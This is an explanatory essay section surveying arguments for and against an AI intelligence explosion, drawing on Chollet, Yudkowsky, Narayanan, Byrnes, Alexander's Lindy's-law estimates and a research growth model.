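Several writers accept that language models will do much of AI research, and that better models will result, but still expect progress to stay roughly on its present course. Their reasons don't depend on any estimate of the returns to research. Some think a lack of intelligence rarely holds up progress. Others think that improvement comes from too many people and systems for any one of them to race ahead, or that intelligence isn't the kind of quantity that could explode.

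### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet published an essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" in 2017. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered it point by point the same year in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky founded MIRI and has argued since the 1990s that AI could rapidly improve itself.

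Chollet argued that intelligence is always part of a larger system. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, because it is built for a body with hands, a mouth and a moving head. Children who grow up outside human society never acquire language. He concluded that improving the brain alone can't raise intelligence without limit, just as a factory can't keep raising its output by speeding up only the conveyor belt. He added that people with exceptionally high IQs don't gain exceptional power over the world, as they should if brains were the limiting factor.

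Chollet also relied on the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no method of solving problems beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. He concluded that general intelligence doesn't exist. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial and Chollet's use of it "not a promising sign".

Yudkowsky showed what is wrong with the inference by using a simple rule for predicting coin flips, Laplace's rule of succession. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the next flip this probability of being heads:

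(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After four heads and no tails, the rule gives heads a probability of 5/6. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives about two thirds. The rule can learn the bias of any coin, so it is more general than a rule that always gives 73%. But if heads and tails strictly alternate, it keeps giving about 50%, while a person soon sees the pattern and predicts every flip. The person is the more general learner in any world that contains such patterns, as ours does. The theorem averages over all possible worlds, and in nearly all of them the past is no help in predicting the future. So it doesn't rule out a machine that is more general than people in our world.

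Chollet's point about environments doesn't depend on the theorem. Yudkowsky accepted that a mind needs some experience of its surroundings but denied that it must need a lot or acquire it slowly. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go only by playing against itself, went far beyond human play in three days. The differences between people, including those with high IQs, reveal little about a much larger or faster mind, because all human brains have nearly the same design and size. Similarly, the fact that even the smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets was never a reason to think humans couldn't build them.

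Go suits Yudkowsky's argument because the game's whole environment fits inside a computer. A new drug has to be tested in human bodies, whose responses no program can speed up by thinking. AI research falls in between, because its experiments run on computers but the large ones need months and many chips. Chollet's argument is therefore weaker for AI research, where an explosion would begin, than for most things people hope a superintelligence would do.

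### Science as a self-improving system

Chollet's other main argument came from the history of science. Scientists use the results of science to do more science, so science has been improving itself for centuries, yet he considered its progress "measurably linear". In his view, physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the half century before, and mathematics was advancing no faster in 2017 than in 1920. When one part of a system like this improves, other parts become bottlenecks. For example, researchers need longer training and narrower specialties as knowledge grows. Chollet expected AI to become part of this process without changing its linear pace.

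He even claimed that no complex system in the real world grows exponentially, following the rule X(t + 1) = a × X(t) with a greater than 1. Yudkowsky replied that world economic output is an obvious counterexample. Yudkowsky was right, but an economy that grows 3% a year takes about 23 years to double. The example shows that growth can compound despite bottlenecks, but not whether it can do so quickly.

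Yudkowsky's explanation of why science is slow is a stronger objection to Chollet. Every new scientist has to learn from scratch and can share knowledge only through speech and writing, whereas a computer can copy it. Yudkowsky also imagined AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but have to run their experiments on ordinary computers. He guessed that progress might be 50 times faster, which would fit a year's work into about a week. Nobody has measured this. But Chollet had claimed that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI, which would be true only if faster thinking barely sped up progress.

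The computer scientist Boaz Barak took a middle position in a blog post that December. He agreed with Chollet that people who change history rarely do so by intelligence alone, but he thought science had been accelerating because its advances help produce further advances. Computer simulations help physicists, and quantum physics helps engineers build new computers. Barak expected better tools to continue this acceleration without a population of artificial geniuses. He thought progress could speed up for a long time without years of progress ever happening in months.

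The claim about mathematics no longer holds. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), mathematicians used to resolve a landmark conjecture perhaps once a decade. In ten days in November 2026, AI systems helped produce a machine-checked proof of the 167-year-old Riemann hypothesis, proofs that separate major classes of algebraic problems by difficulty, and many smaller results. A 16-year-old student generated some of the smaller results with an AI system she ran from her laptop.

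Mathematics has unusually few bottlenecks, since a proof needs no laboratory and a program can check it. The events of November therefore fit Chollet's general idea that bottlenecks determine the speed of progress. But they contradict his belief that better artificial minds would make little difference, at least in fields where thinking was the bottleneck.

Chollet still emphasises what AI can't do alone. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes him as saying that AI "cannot operate without supervision" and can't do any job from 2022 end to end, not even a translator's. But his company, Ndea, is trying to build AI that improves itself through experience. The Decoder describes a system that would add new abstractions to a library as it solves problems, with the aim of accelerating science. That plan fits Chollet's prediction that AI would join civilization's long process of self-improvement, but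 it is harder to reconcile with the claim that better minds wouldn't change the pace.

### From the laboratory to the economy

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known recent case for gradual change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so the word doesn't mean that AI's effects will be minor. They distinguish inventing new AI methods from developing products and from people adopting those products. Each stage has its own speed limits, so they expect the economic transformation to take decades. They reject fast takeoff scenarios and describe their forecast as the median outcome, without giving probabilities.

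In July 2026, Narayanan updated the argument in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference. He concentrated on the last and slowest stage of their framework, in which whole industries reorganise. When electricity arrived, factory owners tried putting electric generators where their steam engines had been, which didn't work well. It took 40 years to work out that electric power could go wherever it was needed, so a factory could be arranged around an assembly line. Owners also had to change how they trained and hired workers. Narayanan thinks this reorganisation has barely begun for AI, even in software engineering.

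People can be slow to use even a product they already have. Narayanan, quoted by the technology publisher O'Reilly, cites figures from Sam Altman showing that on a given day, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7% of its paying users had been using its reasoning models.

*AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply, compares AI with smartphones and social media, which spread in years instead of decades. It also objects that Narayanan and Kapoor measured adoption with surveys of adults, which leave out much business use. This dispute matters a great deal for jobs and economic growth but much less for an intelligence explosion.

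An AI company that automates its own research is its own customer, so it doesn't have to persuade hospitals to buy anything or wait for new labor laws. In an essay on the Foundation for American Innovation's blog, Dean Ball considers it entirely possible that automated research will dramatically accelerate AI while most of the public and most policymakers hardly notice. Pundits would then say that the promises had again come to nothing.

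Slow adoption could still delay research indirectly, because customers' payments help fund the next data center. Some skills also depend on real-world use. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation between Narayanan and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, Cotra summarises Narayanan's view that self-driving cars and travel-booking agents have to learn from real-world failures, and that people may not want to be test subjects. Writing code and running experiments depend far less on the public's willingness to tolerate failures.

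Narayanan said in the keynote that his framework is correct "unless and until" a discontinuity arrives, for example through recursive self-improvement, so he doesn't claim that slow adoption rules out an explosion. He therefore needs a separate reason to expect no discontinuity, and he gave one in a September 2026 post about a chart of how much of its work Anthropic had automated. He argued that automating tasks, automating a whole process and making faster progress are three different things, and that none of them amounts to an explosion.

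Narayanan's precedent is software engineering. Writing and debugging code was about a third of the work. Engineers also decide what to build, and they have to understand, test and maintain the result well enough to be accountable for it. If AI made coding instantaneous and the rest took as long as before, a project would go at most one and a half times as fast. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, and Narayanan finds that they release software moderately faster, with unclear benefits for users. He expects the same in AI research, with AI doing whatever people can specify as a task and people doing the work between the tasks, which is hard to specify but essential.

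Two of Narayanan's other observations support this. He and his colleagues tested the AI agents that leading companies had released over about two years and found that accuracy had risen dramatically but reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed on the same 70% of tasks, or it might fail unpredictably on any of them. A company can let the first agent do those tasks unsupervised, but somebody has to check everything the second one does. Narayanan also points out that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. If all researchers rely on similar models, their ideas may become more alike, so a laboratory could run many more experiments and publish many more papers without making more progress.

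The comparison with software is limited because a software company has to find out what its customers want, whereas an AI laboratory can often score a new training method automatically. People who expect an explosion can also accept that today's agents disappoint in ordinary jobs. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, recalls arguing for a year and a half that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. He now expects superintelligence by 2030 anyway.

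Narayanan's forecast also depends partly on what companies choose to do. He welcomes the human bottleneck because it keeps people in control, and he wants regulators to focus on any closed loop that would remove it. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that people still select the research goals, validate the results and oversee the computing infrastructure. OpenAI has said that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe. But a company falling behind its competitors might remove the bottleneck if it could, so this part of the argument is as much a recommendation as a prediction.

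Even if a company did get AI to improve itself, Narayanan doesn't think superintelligence would follow automatically. "Recursive self-improvement" could mean a model that tries thousands of small changes to its design and keeps those that work, which he calls glorified hyperparameter search (the automated tuning of a model's settings). It could also mean a system that replaces the creativity of hundreds of thousands of AI researchers. He accepts that the first, near-term kind could greatly improve speed and efficiency, which are easy to verify, but doubts that it would do the same for creativity, which nobody knows how to test. And a cure for cancer would still need clinical trials, which can take 10 to 15 years.

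These limits apply mainly to what AI could do for the world. If automated research made AI a thousand times more efficient within a few months, that would be an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues use the term, even if clinical trials took as long as before. So part of the disagreement is about whether an explosion has to be visible outside the laboratory.

### Improvement without a single self

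In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. In practice, a new model depends on earlier models, but also on chip designers, published research, data from many sources and the work of thousands of people, whereas I. J. Good imagined a machine that designs a better machine. Chollet made a similar point in 2017, when he wrote that civilization as a whole would create superhuman AI and that no individual could.

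The engineer Eric Drexler developed the idea furthest in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report. He proposed treating advanced AI as a growing collection of services, such as translating documents or designing circuits, which he called comprehensive AI services. Some services would develop and test new ones, so the technology as a whole would improve itself without any single system rewriting its own code or having the goal of becoming more powerful. In a related argument published in *Science* in 2026, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and his co-authors argued that intelligence has always grown through social organisation, and that its next great expansion will look more like a growing city than a single enormous mind.

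The statistician Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, also treats AI as an economic and social phenomenon. In an interview, *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), he calls superintelligence "a science-fiction term" and regrets that it dominates public debate.

Spreading AI research across many groups could slow it down. If half of the ideas in a company's new models come from universities and competitors, and the company still has to wait for those, then completely automating its own half could at most double its progress. Large groups are also hard to coordinate. Yudkowsky's example is a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who had agreed on their moves in an online forum, with four strong players to guide them. The crowd had thousands of times as much brain matter, but its members could combine their ideas only by writing to one another.

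Yudkowsky drew a different lesson from that game. If people combine their abilities so badly, then one better system, or many systems that exchange information faster than people can, might outdo a whole civilization's effort at a particular problem. A company could also run its automated researchers together and give them access to everything outsiders publish.

The distributed view mainly concerns the form that improvement takes and leaves its speed largely open. Drexler called automated research and development the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, and Agüera y Arcas and his co-authors still call the process they expect an "explosion". Chan and colleagues, who think a software-driven explosion is possible, also picture a workforce of millions of AI copies. The distributed view does weaken the old story in which one machine becomes intelligent before any other and then far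 surpasses everyone else.

### Whether intelligence is something that can explode

A more philosophical objection is that there may be no single quantity for an explosion to increase. Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, argued this in a 2017 essay, The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. Nobody can put a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and a gorilla in order of intelligence, he wrote, because each is good at different kinds of thinking. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns. Kelly expected AI to produce many new kinds of mind, each with its own strengths and trade-offs, in "a Cambrian explosion rather than a nuclear explosion". (The Cambrian explosion was the rapid appearance of many new kinds of animal more than 500 million years ago.)

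The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make the argument more precise in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They consider a system generally intelligent to the degree that it can use information to reach many different goals in many kinds of environment. There are countless goals and environments, and no neutral way to decide how much each should count. A graph of exponentially growing intelligence needs a scale on its vertical axis, and they think any scale would be arbitrary.

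Suppose system A scores 90 on research and 20 on everyday judgment, and system B scores 60 on both. If the two abilities count equally, B is ahead by 60 to 55. If research counts for 80% of the total, A is ahead by 76 to 60. Nothing about the systems shows which weighting is correct. This problem is more serious than Ord's difficulty with chess ratings, where everyone agrees on which program is better and only the size of the gap depends on the scale.

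The objection doesn't apply if a new system is better than the old one at everything, because it then comes out ahead however the abilities are weighted. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to develop as "strange intelligence", superhuman in some areas and poor in others. Even in the areas where it excels, they expect it to occasionally make mistakes that few people would make.

Recognizing an intelligence explosion doesn't require a general scale of intelligence. Suppose a system is superhuman only at AI research. It designs better AI than any human team but can't run a shop or comfort a child. There may be no answer to whether it is more intelligent than a person, but it could still build a successor in six months, which builds the next in three, and so on. Anyone could confirm the acceleration by recording the dates and applying a fixed test, such as how much compute each system needs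 to train a model to a given standard. Good's argument didn't need a general scale either, because its main step depends on the ability to design machines.

Kelly's essay allows for this case. His list of possible minds includes one that can create a greater mind, "but no more", and another that can create a greater mind, which then creates a still greater one. Whether AI will be the first kind or the second is a question about AI research, and it can't be answered by pointing to the variety of possible minds.

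The objection is much stronger against the conclusion, which people often draw, that an explosion in AI research ability would carry over to other fields. A system that became a thousand times better at AI research wouldn't necessarily become better at medicine, politics or war. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against inferring broad ability from excellent performance at one type of task. Kelly calls the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back "thinkism". He argues that nobody can discover how cells age by thinking about the existing data, because much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet.

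Research isn't a single ability either, since it takes judgment as well as coding. A strange intelligence might be excellent at most parts of the work but incapable of one, and it would get stuck there unless a person stepped in. Calling AI "superhuman at research" therefore assumes that it will be at least adequate at every part of the job. If it isn't, the outcome would look much like Narayanan's forecast, with people doing the work between the tasks AI does. That is a good reason for doubt, but the argument now depends on what AI can do rather than on the meaning of "intelligence".

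Kelly also claimed that the inputs to AI were growing exponentially but its performance was not. This is out of date by at least one measure, since the length of the software tasks that Anthropic's best model can handle grew 180-fold in two years.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects human-level AI by 2029, gave Kelly a better argument than Kelly's own. Kurzweil said that AI advances in levels, and that each new level takes exponentially more effort. If each level takes twice as much effort as the last, a workforce that doubles every year gains one level a year, so progress looks steady. But if AI did the work and each new level more than doubled the effective workforce, progress would accelerate. Steady progress in the years when people did the work doesn't rule that out.

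### What gradual progress would look like

Progress could be very fast without an explosion. If software improvements kept doubling training efficiency every four and a half months, as Chan and colleagues estimate they do now, training would become about ten thousand times more efficient in five years. Unlike people who expect an explosion, gradualists predict that this pace won't jump as AI takes over more of the research. Narayanan expects no sudden change even when AI performs every task that people can specify. Naam reaches a similar forecast by estimating the strength of the feedback loop.

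The researcher Ege Erdil is close to this position, although he doesn't rule out an explosion. In November 2026 he debated Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence in 2027. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he predicts that AI in 2027 will be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest online store for computer games, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Both men think the world needs a plan whether or not there is an explosion.

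## Whether needing a new paradigm would delay an explosion

People who think language models can't reach general intelligence often conclude that an intelligence explosion must be far off. In doing so, they assume that the missing method will take a long time to find, and they overlook the possibility that, once found, it would improve much faster than language models have.

### Estimating the wait

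In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander assumes for the sake of argument that language models will never become AGI, and asks how different their replacement would have to be. He lists landmark advances in AI: neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and reasoning at length in 2024. He treats the list as a family tree and asks where AGI would branch off. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and probably deep learning too. Critics such as LeCun and Marcus usually think the field went wrong at the transformer or the language model.

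Alexander then estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a thing's expected remaining life equals its age. He explains the reasoning in another essay from the same month, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten). If a geyser last erupted ten minutes ago, someone who knows nothing else about geysers can expect another eruption fairly soon. If the last eruption was 100,000 years ago, another within the next hour would be an extraordinary coincidence.

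A formula makes this precise. Suppose T years have passed since the last big advance, and today is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap between that advance and the next. The next advance is more than t years away only if the whole gap is longer than T + t, so that less than T/(T + t) of it has passed. The probability of this is the same fraction:

P(wait > t) = T / (T + t)

The probability is one half when t equals T, so the median wait is as long as the time already passed. It is one quarter when t equals T/3, so the 25th percentile is a third of that time. The transformer is nine years old, so the median wait for an equally big advance is nine years and the 25th percentile is three. For deep learning, which Alexander dates to sixteen years ago, the figures are sixteen years and a little over five. He concludes that people who think AGI needs an advance as big as one of these should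 still see a 25% chance of it within three to five years. Many believers in language models expect AGI to take about that long.

The same formula gives a 25% chance of waiting more than three times T, which is 27 years for an advance like the transformer and 48 for one like deep learning. It is therefore a good reason not to be sure that a new paradigm is decades away, but it doesn't justify being sure that one is close.

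The formula also isn't quite Lindy's law as people usually state it. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper about how long alien civilizations might emit detectable signals, derives the law for average lifetimes. For the average to grow in proportion to age, very long waits must be rarer than under Alexander's formula, which gives a median wait of T but an infinite average. If the average wait were equal to T, the probability of waiting longer than t would be the square of T/(T + t). The 25th percentile for the transformer would then fall from three years to about seventeen months. Alexander admits that he doesn't know what this family of curves would mean for AI.

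### What the estimate assumes

The result depends heavily on which past advance the next one is assumed to resemble. Dating deep learning from AlexNet in 2012 instead of 2010 only moves the 25th percentile from 5.3 years to 4.7. But the 25th percentile would be eight months if AGI needed an advance the size of the 2024 work on reasoning, and almost twenty years if it needed one the size of multi-layer networks. The two sides disagree mostly about which comparison is right, which the formula can't show.

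Each estimate also relies on a single gap that hasn't ended yet. In 2009, the latest landmark on Alexander's list was 42 years old. The formula would have given a 25% chance of another by 2023 and an even chance by 2051, but by his dating, deep learning arrived in 2010. One early arrival doesn't refute a rule about probabilities, but it shows that a single gap is weak evidence about the length of the next one. Today also may not be a random moment in the gap. If people mostly ask about the next paradigm while the current one is new and exciting, the formula will tend to underestimate the wait.

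The transformer turned out to be excellent for language, but an equally important advance might instead make robots more agile or chips more efficient, without fixing the weaknesses of language models. If only half of such advances would supply what AGI needs, the chance of getting a suitable one within three years falls from 25% to about 13%.

Even the size of an advance is hard to measure. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, start from an earlier estimate that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They tested important innovations from that period in small experiments and could account for less than a tenfold gain. In their summary, *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, they attribute most of the improvement to innovations that save proportionally more compute in larger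 training runs. An idea that saves little compute on a few chips could therefore matter as much as the transformer in a modern data center. This helps Alexander's case, because companies can now try ideas at the scale where they help most. But it also means that counting the years between ideas leaves out the growth in compute, which accounts for much of their importance.

A separate argument, based on the cost of computing, gives a lower estimate. It appeared in a discussion on the forum LessWrong of *Foom and Doom 1*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. One reader saw no compelling reason to expect a much better paradigm within five or ten years if language models fail, and called this "a big sigh of relief". Another replied that a training run using about as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime, perhaps 3 × 10^23 operations, now cost roughly $200,000 and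 would cost about $30,000 in five years. Many more people will then be able to afford experiments on that scale. The second reader thought such reasons alone could justify a probability of at most about 25% that a much better paradigm arrives within ten years. Even 25% is too high to justify much relief, and Alexander's formula gives 53% over the same period for an advance like the transformer and 38% for one like deep learning.

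### Would the search go faster now?

Alexander thinks the wait for a new paradigm will probably be shorter than Lindy's law suggests. Later discoveries in a field are usually harder, but he argues that growing numbers of researchers tend to cancel this out, and AI has gained researchers at an unprecedented rate. He also expects a new idea to reach its full effect sooner than the transformer did. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, mostly because companies had to scale up, and they have now built the data centers.

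Both points are weaker for a radically different method. Most funding goes to work on language models, so the number of people looking for a replacement has grown much less than the field as a whole. And spare computing power helps only if the new method has something to learn from. LeCun's approach needs large amounts of video, and Silver's needs an environment for the system to explore.

Alexander's last argument is that companies have no reason to gamble on new paradigms while scaling works. If scaling stopped working, he expects "a few months of confusion" while they try out ideas they already have, after which progress would continue from where it left off. On this view, even someone who thinks language models will fail would forecast best by extending the present trend.

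This fits poorly with his own use of Lindy's law. If the companies with the most computing power won't search seriously until scaling fails, the years before then count for less than the formula assumes. A few months would be enough only if one of the stored ideas already works. Researchers had multi-layer networks for four decades before deep learning took off, so they may not recognize the right idea even if they already have it. The search has begun, and LeCun, Silver and Sutskever have raised billions of dollars for it, but no one knows whether they are close.

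### Language models as the finders

Language models might shorten the search for their own replacement without being generally intelligent. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, says one need not believe that scaling will make a model learn continuously. "It might invent a way to solve continual learning, because it's a researcher," he told Transformer. The writer of a forum post, *Beliefs and position mid 2026* (2026), doubts that transformers will be transformative by themselves but expects them to speed up the search for new architectures, and so forecasts a range of two to ten years, with the shorter end more likely.

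Coding agents can already do much of the work in such a search. An agent can read old papers, pick a neglected idea, write the program, run a small experiment and compare the result with a standard model. Suppose one neglected idea in 500 is a real successor and each takes a month to test. One researcher would need almost 42 years to try them all, while a hundred agents working at the same speed would need five months if the company had enough computing power to run a hundred experiments at once. The agents wouldn't need to be good at judging which ideas were promising, because they would try all of them.

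But they would need a test that identifies the right idea. The argument is weakest here, because a new paradigm often does badly at first. It may overtake the old one only at a scale nobody would pay for unless they already believed in it, or it may be good at something the usual benchmarks don't measure. Somebody then has to decide which of 500 disappointing results to retry with a thousand times more computing power.

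A language model may not decide well, because it learns from what people have written, and most of that reflects the paradigm of the time. A model trained on the AI literature up to 2011 would probably have learned that neural networks were a backwater. Reinforcement learning could correct this bias if there were thousands of past paradigm shifts to practice on, but Alexander's list has six landmarks in about seventy years. Anthropic's tests of research judgment don't cover this kind of decision, since the models suggested only the next step in an existing project. Marblestone himself doubts that language models will manage it soon, because he thinks leaving the current paradigm will be too hard for them.

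Demis Hassabis drew a similar distinction at an event in April 2026, recorded in Y Combinator's *Demis Hassabis*. AlphaGo's move 37 surprised expert players, but he wants a system that could invent Go from a short description, such as a game that takes five minutes to learn and many lifetimes to master. He said today's systems clearly can't do this, but allowed that the only thing missing might be a sufficiently creative person to use them.

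Most people are bad at recognizing new paradigms too. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten recalls leaving an AI doctoral program in 2016, believing deep learning was a fad. The field succeeded anyway because a few stubborn researchers disagreed with the majority. Thousands of copies of one model might all agree with one another, leaving no dissenters to pursue an unpopular idea. A company could address this by letting people with unusual convictions choose the ideas and using the models for everything else. The search for a new paradigm would then go faster, but it would still depend on having the right people.

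Byrnes (2025) is more sceptical. He expects language models to help with the search only as earlier research tools did, and he compares them to Google and the programming library PyTorch. One of his own examples now weakens that comparison. Writing in June 2025, he cited the Riemann hypothesis, then unsolved despite a million-dollar prize, to show that a large reward doesn't guarantee a quick discovery. That point still holds, but AI systems helped produce the machine-checked proof of the hypothesis in November 2026 that VentureBeat describes, and neither Google nor PyTorch ever contributed to mathematics in this way.

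Byrnes discussed *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (Byrnes, 2026) with readers in the summer of 2026, and argued that mathematicians can use concepts they already have to quickly understand other mathematical results by AI. On his account, a language model absorbs centuries of human ideas by imitation, and reinforcement learning then adds a little. AlphaZero, by contrast, surpassed centuries of human ideas about chess and Go in 72-hour training runs. He still thinks people can figure things out in a way that language models can't, "not now and not ever".

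If he is right, language models won't build a new science from nothing, but they may not have to. The transformer was largely a new arrangement of parts researchers already knew, and its successor might also be only a small step from existing ideas.

### A later but more sudden takeoff

Byrnes agrees with LeCun that language models won't become generally intelligent, but he expects a more abrupt takeoff than most people who think they will. He thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that today's systems lack, and he bases this on the human brain. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, and the instructions for the whole brain have to fit in a fairly small genome. The brain evolved on the African savannah, yet humans with the same brain design later developed farming, science and rockets. He concludes that a learning algorithm with these abilities exists and that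 researchers haven't worked it out.

He guesses that a brain-like system could learn everything it needs from scratch on a single gaming graphics processor. That would take 2 × 10^22 operations, about a thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-4. At the price quoted in the LessWrong discussion, it would cost about $13,000. Tens of thousands of groups could afford that, so governments couldn't control the technology by watching a few giant data centers.

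Byrnes also expects that getting from the first impressive brain-like system to superintelligence would take very little research, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years over at most two years. A language model reaches human level quickly by imitating people, but it then has few examples of anything better. A brain-like system would learn more like AlphaZero, improving without human examples to copy. It might look useless for years, but once it could reach human level by itself, the same process would carry it further, and its developers could make it larger and faster or run many copies.

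He explains the contrast with a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

rate of improvement = effort / difficulty of improving

In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence, takeoff is fast because an enormous automated workforce gets through very difficult research. Byrnes notes that the scenario has millions of person-years of research going into the stretch that he thinks would take 30 person-years or fewer. In his scenario, the research is easy enough for a small group to do. AI systems that can improve AI would appear only towards the end and shorten a period that was already short. Much of his takeoff is therefore not an intelligence explosion in Chan and colleagues' sense, because people would still be doing most of the research.

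A reply published below the essay disputes almost every step of its argument. The reply's writer expects a weaker version of the new paradigm to come first, probably combined with language models and trained on a huge cluster. Such a system could automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone trained a superintelligence on a gaming processor. The central ideas behind language models can be explained in about 30 pages, yet turning them into today's systems took years. Chess and Go programs also took many years to go from the level of weak human players to that of the best. The writer estimates that even AlphaZero would need 30 to 300 times more computation to go from skilled human play to a level far beyond any human.

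How much that last figure matters depends on the starting point. If the first human-level system cost $13,000 to train, 300 times as much would be about $4 million, which many companies could pay at once. If it needed most of a large data center, 300 times that capacity would take years to build. The main dispute is therefore over how much computation the first working version needs, which nobody can measure before the system exists. Byrnes doesn't defend his guess in the essay, or his belief that language models will fall short. The reply is better supported, because most technologies started out inefficient, but the brain shows that far more efficient learning is possible.

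Byrnes thinks the new paradigm is "probably" 5 to 25 years away. So he expects a delay compared with people who think language models will set off an explosion in the next year or two. He doesn't find the delay reassuring, because the world would get less warning and even 25 years is soon enough to require preparation now.

### Even odds

Hassabis thinks less is missing. In the Y Combinator interview he put the chance that AGI still needs one or two big ideas at "about 50-50", and he doubted that it needs more than two. He named inconsistency as an unsolved problem, in addition to the gaps in learning, memory and reasoning that Fortune reported. But he was confident that pretraining, human feedback and step-by-step reasoning would be part of the final design. Unlike Byrnes, he has in mind ideas that would extend language models rather than replace them.

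In October, Hassabis shortened his earlier forecast for AGI from 3–5 years to 2–3 years, according to the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). By AGI he means a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind.

Someone can take a missing paradigm seriously and still expect AGI soon. Hassabis has given even odds that something big is missing. Suppose he also gives AGI a 75% chance within three years if nothing is missing, and a 25% chance if an idea is. The overall chance is then 50%, which is enough to make three years his median. The 25% happens to be Alexander's figure for an advance like the transformer over the same period. Hassabis hasn't published such a breakdown, and he may have changed his odds since April.

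Opinions about language models and about an explosion therefore vary independently, and each combination has supporters. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, expects language models to lead to an explosion. A LessWrong commenter who had earlier written *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* ("foom" is slang for a very fast takeoff) argues that models slightly above human level could produce training data for slightly better ones, but that this is much harder than many people assume. LeCun expects neither general intelligence from language models nor a sudden transition after they are replaced. Hassabis gives even odds on whether a new paradigm is needed.

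| Are LLMs enough for AGI? | Explosion or similarly sudden takeoff likely | Explosion unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Daniel Kokotajlo | *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* |
| No | Byrnes | Yann LeCun |

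## Whether the self-improvement loop can sustain itself

Whether an intelligence explosion would follow once AI does the research depends on whether each gain speeds up the next by more than the growing difficulty of the remaining problems slows it down, and on whether there is enough compute, data and time. Settling the questions about paradigms would not answer this. Most recent work on the subject adapts an equation economists already used for how ideas build on earlier ideas in ordinary industries. The equation makes the disagreement precise, but researchers have only rough estimates of the numbers that go into it.

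### The growth model

Let A be the efficiency of AI software. When A doubles, developers need half as much computing power for the same result. The equation comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995, and Ord writes it as

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

The left side is how fast efficiency rises. L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each of them is. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. Doubling the number of researchers doubles progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.4 if λ is 0.5, because some researchers pursue the same ideas or get in one another's way.

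The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to L^λ A^(−β). If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays fixed, every doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate. Whenever β is above zero, a field needs more and more researchers to maintain the same growth rate.

AI could supply them. Suppose AI does all the research and runs on a fixed stock of chips, C. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = CA. Putting this into the equation gives

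dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The growth rate is now proportional to A^(λ−β). Each doubling of efficiency multiplies this rate by 2^λ, because the workforce has doubled, and divides it by 2^β, because the next ideas are harder to find. Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, but slows down if λ is smaller, even though AI does all the work and keeps getting better at it.

Here r, the returns to research effort, is the ratio λ/β, so growth speeds up when r is above 1. Chan and colleagues also use r this way, but Ord uses it for the exponent 1+λ−β. Both quantities are above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, but their values usually differ. If λ = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the ratio is 2 and the exponent is 1.5.

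The ratio r = λ/β determines whether growth speeds up, and the difference λ−β determines how quickly. If λ is 0.2 and β is 0.1, r is again 2, but each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by only 7%. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, each doubling raises the growth rate by 41%.

Solving the equation gives the growth rate at any time t:

g(t) = g₀ / (1 − (λ−β) g₀ t)

Here g₀ is the initial growth rate. If g₀ is 1 per year, efficiency at first doubles about every eight months. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the denominator is 1 − 0.5t, so growth is twice as fast after one year and ten times as fast after 1.8 years, by which time efficiency has risen a hundredfold.

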